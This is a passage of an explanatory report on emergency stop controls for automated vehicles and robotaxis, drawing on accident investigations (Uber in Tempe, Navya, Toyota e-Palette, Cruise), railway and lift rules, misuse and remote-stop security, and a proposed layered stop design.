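That alarm came late because of how Uber had divided the work between the ADS and the operator. To avoid false alarms, its engineers had made the ADS suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her when that second began. If even the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the ADS would only slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking during automated driving because its radar might interfere with the ADS. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it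 less severe.

The design therefore relied on the operator when she was least able to help. About five months earlier, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, leaving one person to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. Supervisors had camera recordings of the operators but rarely reviewed them.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of operator complacency as a contributing factor. Uber later put two people back in each car and added a camera that sent an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also let the automated driving system brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, but none of these changes involved a better stop button.

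### The Las Vegas shuttle

The attendant of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas was watching the road and used the emergency stop, but it didn't help because a lorry was moving towards him.

The shuttle, built by the French company Navya, had no steering wheel or pedals. On 8 November 2017, its first day of public service, it was carrying seven passengers when a lorry began reversing into an alley ahead. The NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) reports that the shuttle detected the lorry at 45 metres and began to slow at 30. When it was 3.1 metres from the lorry and moving at less than 1 km/h, the attendant pressed one of two emergency stop buttons on the wall opposite the doors.

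Each emergency stop button on the shuttle switched off the motor, applied three types of brakes and turned on the hazard lights. But Navya had programmed the shuttle to stop 3 metres from an obstacle, so the attendant pressing one made almost no difference to where it stopped. The lorry kept reversing. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, and the attendant hit the window with his palm. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the lorry's front tyre struck it, but nobody was injured.

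The attendant needed to sound a horn or reverse the shuttle, and he could have done either with a hand-held controller. The controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin, and he did not take it out. He told investigators that he had considered driving the shuttle manually but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which matched the policy of Keolis, the company running the service.

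Eleven seconds is a long time for someone already holding a controller, but much less so for someone who has to open a compartment, take the controller out and switch the shuttle to manual mode. The emergency stop had switched off the motor, so the attendant may also have had to restore power, though the NTSB does not describe how.

The NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the lorry driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop farther away. It listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing factor. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

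This accident is weak evidence against the emergency stop, which worked as Navya had designed it. The attendant was alert, but Keolis's policy for storing the other controls prevented him from making good use of the time he had. A passenger in a stationary robotaxi could face the same problem, since no passenger stop control in current robotaxis lets the passenger reverse.

### The e-Palette in Tokyo

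On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette, a small electric bus, struck a visually impaired judo athlete at a crossing in the Paralympic village in Tokyo. The operator used both an on-screen control and a physical one, but too late to prevent the collision. The athlete suffered a minor leg injury.

Accounts of the accident differ. BusinessLIVE's *Toyota ends use of self-driving car in Olympic Village* (2021) reported Toyota's early explanation that the operator had been turning the bus with a joystick at 1 or 2 km/h. Japan's official investigators later found, in *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), that the bus was in its automatic mode, in which the operator could start or slow it but not steer or accelerate. They also classed the bus as Level 2, so the operator was legally responsible for watching the road throughout.

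The operator stood at a touch panel with buttons marked GO and SLOW DOWN. A short press of SLOW DOWN lowered the speed limit, and a long press stopped the bus gently. The emergency stop was a separate physical switch, which braked harder and cut all power.

The bus slowed almost to a stop by itself as it approached the crossing. The operator then pressed GO, and the bus began accelerating to its programmed speed. About four seconds before the bus stopped, the athlete turned towards the crossing. The operator pressed SLOW DOWN just before the athlete stepped into the road. Toyota (2021) adds that the bus's sensors also triggered automatic braking and that the operator applied the emergency brakes, but the athlete and the bus collided before the bus could stop.

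The Japanese investigators considered the operator's late prediction and judgement one of the causes, but did not blame the touch panel. The operator had an on-screen button for ordinary slowing and a physical switch for emergencies. Both triggered the right kind of action, but choosing between them may have taken time. Toyota's instructions told operators to slow down first if they expected an obstacle to come close, and to use the emergency stop if it was coming too close.

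Pressing GO had also removed an automatic safeguard. Before a restart, the bus monitored both its part of the crossing and the nearby pavement for people. Afterwards, it no longer monitored the pavement. It could still detect an obstacle directly beside or ahead of it, but the operator now had to predict whether somebody on the pavement was about to cross.

Toyota had prepared its operators well to press the switch. They had about 33 hours of practical training, some of it in a simulator that staged near misses, and instructors taught them to keep the left hand close to the emergency stop without leaning on it. These measures make the switch quicker to reach, but they cannot make up for an operator recognising a danger late.

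An operator might also hesitate because pressing the switch disrupted the service. Every other bus running at the time had to stop at a nearby bus stop, and specialists had to restart the bus that had made the emergency stop and send it back to the depot. There is no evidence that this delayed the operator in August. During the Olympic period, operators pressed the switch 42 times, a little more than once a day across a fleet of up to 11 buses, so they were evidently willing to use it. The count does not distinguish presses that prevented a collision from precautions or false alarms.

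The emergency stop cut all power, which unexpectedly erased the detailed sensor data from the accident before the bus could save it. Basic data on speed and the operator's actions survived. A stop control for an automated vehicle should leave the recorder running, or investigators may not be able to tell what the ADS had detected.

Jiji Press (2022) reported that police had referred the operator to prosecutors for negligent driving and found no fault in the vehicle's functions or structure. The investigators, however, also pointed to confusion over who had priority at the crossing and to poor planning of traffic control there. Toyota had asked for traffic lights, but the organisers used human guides instead. After the accident, the organisers increased the number of guides from 6 to more than 20.

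### Wrong buttons and unnoticed modes

In smaller accidents in Japan, attentive operators have used the wrong control or misjudged what the vehicle would do. Japan's transport ministry published reconstructions of several cases in 2025 to advise trial organisers. In one, a bus following an incorrectly programmed route came too close to the kerb as it approached a stop. The operator meant to make an emergency stop but pressed the button for an ordinary one. The bus slowed at its normal rate and scraped the kerb.

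Both buttons worked as designed. The operator had noticed the danger and acted, but having two stop buttons let him choose the wrong one. Designers could separate such buttons by position and feel, or make a hard press of the ordinary button trigger the stronger stop.

In another of the ministry's cases, an operator drove manually around a parked vehicle and then tried to switch back to automated driving. The conditions for switching were not met, so the bus stayed in manual mode. The operator didn't notice and did not steer, and the bus hit a roadside structure. In a third case, the operator was controlling the speed while the ADS steered. Part of the ADS failed and turned the wheel the wrong way. The operator's partial control had blocked the automatic safe stop, and he took over the steering too late.

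A Nagoya University (2022) list of accidents in Japan includes a Navya shuttle that hit a parked car in Tokyo in March 2020. The shuttle had detected the car, but the operator had switched to manual control, which disabled the automatic braking that could have protected against a slow reaction. He made an emergency stop too late to avoid the collision.

These cases suggest that a stop control should never switch off the vehicle's collision avoidance before the vehicle has stopped. When a passenger asks a robotaxi to pull over, for example, it still needs to brake for any cyclist in its path to the kerb.

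### Tesla's monitors in Austin

The safety operators in Tesla's first robotaxis, also called monitors, had to intervene from the front passenger seat. According to Claims Journal's *Humans Emerge as Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups*, the robotaxi developer Pony.ai already had an operator with a red stop button in the passenger seat in 2021, and Cruise had used a similar arrangement in San Francisco.

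A passenger's video shows one early intervention. A delivery van was reversing into a parking space that the Tesla was also steering towards, and the monitor stopped the car, apparently by tapping a button on the central touchscreen. The on-screen control was quick enough because the vehicles were moving slowly and the monitor was paying attention.

Other videos show faults to which a monitor who can only stop the car has no good response. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a car that hesitated at a junction, entered a lane for oncoming traffic and crossed a double yellow line with a monitor aboard. Stopping in the oncoming lane could make matters worse. Another car braked hard near parked police vehicles that were not in its way, and a stop button cannot undo unnecessary braking.

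From September 2025, on trips that included highways, Tesla's monitors sat in the driver's seat, where they could steer as well as brake. In January 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in some cars with no monitor. In early February, Tangermann (2026) reported in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* that Tesla had quietly paused those rides about a week earlier. Tesla has since resumed driving without anyone in the driver's seat.

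Tangermann cites an analysis of NHTSA data by the news site Electrek, which suggested that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing about three times as often as human drivers, even with monitors aboard. The comparison is rough because the fleet was small and robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that an ordinary driver might never report to the police. Tesla had also withheld its descriptions of the crashes from the public data, so outsiders could not tell whether a monitor had tried to intervene, had missed the danger or could have done nothing, as when another car hits a stationary robotaxi from behind.

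People monitoring the vehicle can also stop paying attention completely. Futurism published a passenger's account of a Tesla safety driver who fell asleep at the wheel. A company can respond by shortening shifts and monitoring the operator with a camera, as Uber did after Tempe, but moving the button would not solve this problem.

### Counting a person as a safeguard

Developers of automated vehicles have to decide how much credit to give human intervention when they estimate how safe a vehicle is. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that they should give very little without evidence. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), he and Beth Osyk treat the vehicle and its operator as one system. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is

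rate of ADS failures × share that the operator fails to correct

As the ADS improves, failures become rarer, but the operator also becomes less likely to catch each one. The invented figures below show how this could temporarily make a better ADS more dangerous to test.

| ADS failures that need correction | Share the operator misses | Uncorrected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every 100 km | 1 in 1,000 | 1 every 100,000 km |
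| 1 every 1,000 km | 1 in 100 | 1 every 100,000 km |
| 1 every 10,000 km | 1 in 5 | 1 every 50,000 km |
| 1 every 1,000,000 km | All of them | 1 every 1,000,000 km |

In the third row, the ADS fails a hundred times less often than in the first, but twice as many failures go uncorrected. The last row is the only one in which the ADS is reliable enough to make up for an operator who no longer helps at all. Koopman and Osyk conclude that a developer must show that operators stay alert and can correct the ADS's particular kinds of failure in the time available. A low number of interventions is not sufficient evidence, because the operator may be missing the ADS's mistakes.

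Human operators do correct many errors. A former Waymo operator told Reuters in 2021 that he had intervened about 30 times a day while testing in San Francisco, including when the car did not brake soon enough for red lights. Claims Journal quotes him as saying "You are on your toes". His experience fits the top of the table, where frequent failures keep the operator alert. It is little evidence that an operator would react in time in a service where a failure might occur once in several months.

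Accident reports are also one-sided, because investigators write long reports on presses that came too late, while a successful press may leave only an entry in a company's log. Some of the 42 emergency stops in Tokyo may have prevented injuries. A person is also less likely than a second computer to make the same mistake as the ADS at the same time, because human eyes do not share its software errors. The person and the ADS are not fully independent, though, since darkness or fog can affect both, and a reliable ADS makes the person less attentive.

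A stronger objection is that relying on a person can lead engineers to weaken other protections. Uber designed its ADS to hold back braking partly to give the operator time to act, and the e-Palette did not take the pavement into account after its operator pressed GO. In both cases the person replaced an automatic safeguard instead of adding to it. The person may also take most of the legal blame. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

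Robotaxi companies now tend to make more modest claims about what human intervention can achieve, at least by staff outside the vehicle. Nathaniel Fairfield of Waymo told Reuters that the company did not use remote driving because "we don't think remote humans actually add safety", and cited the risk of connection problems. Tangermann reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave a similar account at a US Senate hearing in February 2026, saying that remote staff offered guidance when a car requested it but that the car remained in charge of the driving. This is consistent with not counting on remote staff to prevent a sudden collision, but passengers still need to be able to stop a car that has misinterpreted the road.

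Developers should assume that an untrained passenger will not press the control in time when a danger is sudden. They should also assume that passengers will sometimes press it unnecessarily, so the safety of the resulting stop matters more than the number of collisions it might prevent. For slower dangers, tests with untrained passengers should record how many press the control and how quickly.

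## Should the control brake at once, pull over or cut the power?

A factory emergency stop cuts a machine's power, but a moving car without power rolls on, because its brakes need power or pressure to work. If air and rolling resistance slowed it by 0.15 m/s² on average, it would take about 640 metres and a minute and a half to stop from 50 km/h. If the car has no steering wheel, nobody can steer it in the meantime, and it may come to rest in a lane where other drivers don't expect it.

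Trains avoid part of this problem because air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, and losing that pressure applies them. Designers of road vehicles can also make one button switch off the motor and apply the brakes, as Navya did in its shuttle. But the vehicle still needs to be able to steer until it stops, and to have somewhere to stop.

### Four stopping actions

| Action | What must still work | What it protects against | Main risks |
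|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | The switch | A motor that keeps driving the car | A long roll without steering |
| Fixed braking by a separate controller | The controller, the brakes and their power supply | An ADS that is frozen or driving dangerously | A rear-end collision, a skid, a fall, or a stop in a bad place |
| Controlled stop in lane | Braking, steering and enough sensing to follow the lane | A blocked road, or an ADS that can no longer change lanes | Standing in traffic |
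| Pull-over by the ADS | Nearly all of the ADS | Fire, illness and most other passenger emergencies | Delay, or a wrong judgement about where to go |

Cutting the power is most useful after the car has stopped, when it prevents a faulty computer from moving the car again. A category 1 stop on a factory machine follows the same order, bringing the machine to a halt before cutting its power.

With fixed braking, the designer has to choose one deceleration for every situation. Harder braking is better on a bend. If the wheels straighten when the ADS fails, the car drifts sideways by roughly s²/2R, where s is the distance it travels before stopping and R is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 200 metres, a car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² drifts about 0.4 metres. At 4 m/s² it drifts about 1.4 metres. A typical car in a 3.5-metre lane has about 0.8 metres to spare on each side,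 so the gentler stop takes it over the line.

On a motorway, gentle braking is better than hard braking. Suppose two cars are travelling at 110 km/h, two seconds apart, and the second driver takes three seconds to react. If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², the second driver can avoid a collision by braking at about 5.4 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², the second driver would need to brake at about 17 m/s², which no ordinary car can do.

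Engineers in Karlsruhe built a brake that could stop a car gently or hard without needing electricity at the moment of use (Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*). A tank of pressurised fluid supplies the stopping force. While the car is working, an electrical signal keeps the tank's valve shut. If the signal stops, the valve opens and the fluid presses on the brakes. A second valve controls how hard it presses, and stays where it is when the power goes. Several times a second, a planning computer sets this second valve to the deceleration that would be safest if the electrical system failed in the next quarter of a second.

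The design also assumes a weak lock, which the team had not yet built, that holds the steering at its current angle so that the car continues round the bend it is on. In 70 test stops from about 30, 50 and 70 km/h, the car's path to standstill was predictable to within 6 metres. The researchers tested the planning computer separately in simulated traffic, but they had no realistic model of how other drivers would react, so they could not estimate how many collisions the system would prevent.

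A stop button could open the same valve, but the valve's setting depends on the ADS's perception of the road. If the ADS has failed to detect a pedestrian, the planner may have selected gentle braking. A passenger-operated version would need a safe default setting that did not depend on the ADS's perception.

A controlled stop in lane solves the steering problem but leaves the car in traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, judge this more dangerous on a motorway than in a city, because traffic approaches the stopped car much faster. City drivers are also more used to stationary vehicles. If a motorway lane carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 20 drivers a minute have to notice the car and avoid it until a queue forms.

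Pulling over usually gives the best result, but it is the hardest option for the ADS, which has to find a gap in the traffic, change lanes and recognise a suitable place to stop. The ADS can also choose a bad place. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in Austin in which several robotaxis pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Kröger and Brettin point out that even a good place may not stay good, because traffic changes. Moving the car again can also be dangerous, because remote staff could lose the connection halfway or a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane. Kröger and Brettin developed their scenarios with a small group of experts, and their risk levels are illustrative, so they identify the dangers without measuring them.

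Better figures may be slow to arrive. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the UN rules for driverless vehicles, points out that the draft does not require a report when a vehicle completes its manoeuvre but stops somewhere unsafe. The draft also does not define an unsafe place.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a stop made without analysing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car happens to end up somewhere safe. If so, a simple hardwired stop can supplement the manoeuvre that EU law requires but cannot replace it.

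### The industry's positions

The first common position on passenger stops came from the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium in June 2019. The consortium said that a robotaxi should have an emergency stop that is "reasonably accessible and always available to passengers", and that designers should protect it against foreseeable misuse, because stopping quickly may mean stopping in traffic. It particularly wanted to avoid unnecessary stops among fast vehicles and stops that are too sudden.

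The consortium recommends pulling over if a place is immediately available and otherwise making a controlled stop in lane, which combines two rows of the table. If the car will be there for a long time, it should have a way to stay in place without power, and it could warn passengers that vehicles may be passing close by. The consortium did not know how best to deter misuse, for example with warning labels, careful placement or a two-motion control, and it called for research. It also left open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop after starting one.

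Making the stop "always available" is difficult because it must work despite the faults that make people want it, but the recommended stop needs a working ADS. The consortium's companion paper on minimal risk conditions covers a disabled ADS, with examples such as exhausted backup power, a cyberattack without a known countermeasure and a swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once. In each case, the consortium considered a stop in the vehicle's path better than letting the car roll until it hit something. But that stop is automatic, and neither paper describes a way for passengers to trigger it.

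SAE International founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) with Ford, General Motors and Toyota in 2019. In its best practice on emergency trip interruption, AVSC (2020) recommended that every robotaxi in a managed fleet have an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. It acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have.

In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), AVSC's director, Edward Straub, distinguished the stop from the call. The stop sends a command that brings the vehicle to a controlled standstill, after which the fleet's staff may restart it. The call connects the passenger to staff, who can reroute the vehicle or have it pull over. ANSI (2020), the US standards institute, adds that these features should be noticeably different from ordinary ones, such as changing the route.

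Accepting a call instead of a stop weakens the 2019 position. A robotaxi whose only emergency control rings a support centre would satisfy AVSC's recommendation, even though a call can go unanswered. Straub reasoned that these vehicles would handle driving problems and internal faults by themselves, so passengers would mostly need help with other emergencies. That may prove right for most presses, but it leaves out the passenger whose car is driving into a closed road.

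SAE International's catalogue still lists the edition of 30 June 2020, with no revision. AVSC instead revised its advice on emergency responders in 2024, published a best practice on behaviour immediately after a crash in 2025, and in December 2025 issued definitions of the different ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. Shared definitions should make incidents easier to compare, but they do not specify what a passenger's button should do.

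In July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with AVSC's parent organisation to develop performance standards for automated vehicles, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026). The campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety responded that these standards should not replace binding federal rules.

### Injuries caused by stopping

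On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, braked suddenly just after leaving a stop. It was travelling at 7.1 mph (about 11 km/h), according to Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*, the city's own account. One of its two passengers slipped from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. WOSU (2020), the local public radio station, described her injuries as minor.

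The low speed did not protect her, because an unbelted passenger starts to slide when the shuttle decelerates faster than friction with the seat can slow the passenger. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, that happens at about 3 m/s², whether the shuttle is travelling at 11 km/h or 50 km/h. The EU's deceleration limit for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers is slightly lower.

Within a week, NHTSA barred 16 shuttles of the same make, EasyMile, from carrying passengers in 10 states. They could still run empty, Insurance Journal reported. A review found that an internal safety mechanism had triggered the brake. In May, NHTSA set out conditions for resuming service. EasyMile called the braking "the safest response" in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive (2020), but agreed to fit seat belts, according to The Verge's *Self-driving shuttle company adds seatbelts in order to resume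 US operations*. Seat belts matter for stop controls too, because a passenger who presses a button that brakes hard may injure someone not wearing a belt.

Seat belts do not prevent every injury from sudden braking. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports, from US workplace-safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch, that sudden braking and swerving injured people in Waymo and Zoox test vehicles at least 24 times in 2024 and 2025. The injuries included whiplash and sprains. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that 11 of the 2025 injuries were to staff of one Waymo contractor, and that another driver missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking.

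These records do not include distance driven, so they cannot show how often hard braking injures someone. Test drivers also spend whole shifts in the cars, and some of the injuries had other causes, such as a steering wheel that caught a driver's hand. The reports concern braking that the cars started themselves. Still, the people injured were working adults who expected the car to do odd things, and a robotaxi also carries children, pregnant women and people with weak bones. A Zoox employee said that the whole system sometimes shuts down and brakes extremely abruptly, even at high speed. An independent backup that brakes hard whenever it loses the main computer can itself regularly cause injuries.

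Sudden braking also puts people outside the car at risk. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after motorcycles ran into the back of two of its vehicles that had braked suddenly, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

The worst of these cases involved a pull-over. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Cruise later found that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its normal procedure of pulling out of traffic. The software had not detected that she was under the car.

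Tandon and colleagues attribute the harm to the sudden stop. By the committee's account, though, the car had already stopped when it began to drag the pedestrian. If it had stayed in its lane, it would have blocked traffic but not injured her a second time. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. California revoked Cruise's permit over claims that the company had shown officials an incomplete video, and Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a driver.

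A passenger's stop request can lead to the same sequence. Someone who feels a bump and presses the button wants the car to stay still, but a control that always triggers a pullover would make it move. After any suspected collision, pressing the button should therefore hold the car where it is until a person has checked around and underneath it.

### Train handles and lift switches

Railways have had passenger emergency handles for well over a century and have learned that braking immediately is sometimes deadly. In 1972 a fire broke out on a Japanese express in the Hokuriku Tunnel, which is nearly 14 kilometres long. The crew stopped the train at once, as the railway's rules required, and 30 people died. The railway later changed its rules so that crews would try to get a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping.

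The European Union's technical rules for trains, in Commission Regulation 1302/2014, build this lesson into the handle. Its effect depends on where the train is:

- At a platform, or just after departure, pulling the handle applies the brakes directly, and the driver can't cancel them until the train has stopped. Someone may be caught in a door.
- Elsewhere, the handle alerts the driver, who has about 10 seconds to acknowledge it. If the driver does nothing, the train brakes automatically. If the driver does respond, the driver can hold off the brakes and choose where to stop.

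A robotaxi could copy the railway rule closely. Its ADS would take the driver's place on the open road, and the car would not move off if anyone pressed the control at the kerb. The most useful part of the rule is that a train brakes if its driver does not respond. A robotaxi that waits for its support staff to confirm a request does the opposite, because it keeps driving if nobody answers. Ten seconds would be far too long for a car to wait, but a working computer can reply in a fraction of a second.

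The comparison with trains is limited because signals keep other trains away from a stopped one, while a car stopped in a motorway lane has no such protection.

AVSC preferred to compare automated vehicles with lifts. Straub wrote that passengers do not control a lift but can stop it or call for help in an emergency. In the United States, anyone in a modern lift can still call for help, but the national safety code, ASME A17.1, no longer allows an ordinary emergency stop switch in a passenger lift with solid walls. It provides instead for a stop switch that needs a key or sits behind a locked cover. Lift engineers usually say the rule changed because pranksters stranded people between floors and an attacker could use the switch to trap a victim.

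The code still calls for an open switch in lift cars with perforated walls, because a passenger's fingers or clothing could catch on the shaft as the car moves. Someone inside may then need to stop the lift because its movement is causing the injury.

This evidence from lifts supports a call button more than a stop button. But lifts can do without the stop switch because they have other protection that doesn't depend on the controller or a passenger. If a lift goes too fast, a mechanical governor trips and clamps grip the rails. A robotaxi has no equally simple device for detecting that it is on the wrong side of the road. Until it does, its designers have less reason than lift makers to lock the stop control away.

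### Misuse

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguished misuse, in which a passenger misunderstands the control, from deliberate abuse. A label can prevent someone from pressing a stop button to ask for music, but it won't discourage a drunk passenger who wants to block a bridge. Cabin cameras and account details probably deter abuse better, because the company can use them to identify and ban the passenger.

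Some presses of the stop control are hard to classify even in hindsight. Koopman (2022), in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, compares an eight-year-old who wants to get out of a school vehicle in the middle of a highway with a 14-year-old who demands a stop because the car is driving into flood water. A rule based on age or sobriety would be hard to enforce and would sometimes disable the control for someone who badly needed it. Koopman also doubts that remote staff can judge every request, since they will be busiest on New Year's Eve or during a natural disaster. It seems safer to let anyone stop the car and to make sure the stop does little damage.

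Strangers can trap a robotaxi without touching any of its controls. An ADS will not drive into a person, so someone can hold the car in place by standing in front of it while others threaten the passengers, who then need the car to leave. Koopman describes the same problem and notes that a human driver may decide to drive off despite the risk of injuring an attacker, and has to accept the consequences. Few companies will want to give that decision to a passenger or a computer.

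A stop control can make such an attack easier, because it stops the car and may keep it there until staff release it. Passengers should therefore be able to cancel a pull-over before the car has stopped. Once it has stopped, they need locked doors that still open from the inside and a quick way to ask staff to move the car. An outside button could help firefighters in a rescue, but any passer-by could press it, so it should do no more than prevent a stationary car from moving.

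### Remote stops and security

Anyone who can send a stop command remotely can misuse it, including support staff, a dishonest employee, a hacker with stolen credentials and a caller who pretends to be a police officer. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey warned that remote staff abroad could create "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to Futurism. He was speaking about the staff's influence on the vehicles in general and did not cite an attack.

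Polish trains carried an old radio system that applied the brakes when it received a particular series of tones, without checking who had sent them. In August 2023, people with cheap radio transmitters used the tones to halt about 20 trains in north-west Poland. Nobody was hurt, but stopping 20 cars this way on a motorway could injure people.

A robotaxi company can reduce the danger by having each car check a cryptographic signature on every command and by limiting how many cars one employee can stop at a time. It can also allow remote commands only to start a pull-over. An attacker who steals such a command can cause a traffic jam but can't make a whole fleet brake hard in fast traffic.

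An attacker has to sit in the car to use a hardwired cabin stop, and can stop only that car. Passengers can also use it to stop the car if someone has taken control of the driving computers, provided that its signal bypasses those computers. Adding a radio receiver to the circuit so that staff could use it too would bring back much of the risk of remote attack.

### A layered design

The strengths and weaknesses of these actions suggest that the control should first request a pull-over, then trigger an independent stop in lane if the request fails.

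1. The passenger presses the main stop control. The ADS begins to slow the car, replies with the place where it will stop, and pulls over.
2. A separate brake controller checks for the reply and measures whether the car is slowing. If neither happens within about a second, it stops the car in its lane.
3. A second, physical control lets the passenger trigger the separate controller directly, even if the ADS has replied.
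4. Once the car is standing still, the controller cuts power to the drive motor. The hazard lights, door releases and data recorder stay on, and the car cannot move until staff have found out what happened and reset it.

The automatic check should not require the car to finish pulling over within a set time. On a motorway the next safe place may be a minute away, and if the timer ran out before then, the car would have to stop in traffic, which the design is meant to avoid.

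Ackermann (2023) developed "Safe Halt", a backup for a German research vehicle. The vehicle's main automated driving system (ADS) continually prepares an emergency path. If the ADS fails, Safe Halt follows the last path it received and uses its own sensors to avoid hitting anything. The system met its requirements in tests, and Ackermann recommended trials on public roads. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues designed software that switches from normal driving to a safe stop, and checked its logic mathematically.

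In a car with fully electronic brakes, the second path also needs another way to slow the wheels. Schrade suggests a parking brake strong enough to slow a moving car, or the drive motor working as a generator. Both differ from the main brakes, so one design error is less likely to disable everything. Relying on the motor would mean keeping its power on until the car had stopped.

The design works well when the ADS has frozen, because the separate controller receives no reply and brakes after about a second. It is less effective when the ADS replies promptly but is wrong. An ADS that has mistaken the oncoming lane for its own may still acknowledge the request and slow down. The automatic check then detects nothing unusual, so the outcome depends on a passenger knowing about the second control and using it. Safe Halt would have a related weakness, because the faulty ADS would have planned the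 emergency path. Safe Halt's own sensors might stop the vehicle before a collision, but they would not return it to the correct lane.

A passenger may panic on a motorway even though the car is driving well. The first press sends the car towards the shoulder or the next exit. If the exit is 2 kilometres away, a car travelling at 90 km/h takes 80 seconds to reach it, which will feel long to the passenger. The screen can show the distance and staff can talk to the passenger, but some people will still use the second control and stop the car in fast traffic.

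One way to soften this is to make the second control brake only while someone holds it. Many ordinary cars already do this with the electronic parking brake: if someone pulls and holds the switch while the car is moving, the car brakes until they let go. A passenger who changes their mind can release the control, and the ADS can carry on to the exit. The drawback is that a passenger who faints, or needs both hands to fend off an attacker, can't complete the stop.

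The next table compares the designs over 1,000 presses, using invented figures. It assumes that the ADS malfunctions in 10 cases. In 4 of them it can still pull over, in 3 it does not reply, and in 3 it replies but keeps driving. Two of the 3 passengers whose ADS replies but keeps driving try the second control, as do 5% of the 990 passengers whose ADS is working properly.

| Design | Faults in which the car stops | Needless stops in lane |
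|---|---|---|
| Pull-over request only | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| Immediate braking only | 10 of 10 | 990 |
| Layered | 9 of 10 | About 50 |

Compared with a pull-over request alone, the layered design stops the car in 5 more of the faults and adds about 50 needless stops in lane. It is worth having if a working stop during a fault prevents more than ten times the harm that a needless one causes. That seems likely on a city street at 30 km/h, where a needless stop mostly annoys the drivers behind. It is much less certain on a motorway, where a designer might reasonably make the second control brake more gently or spend the money on reducing the 5%.
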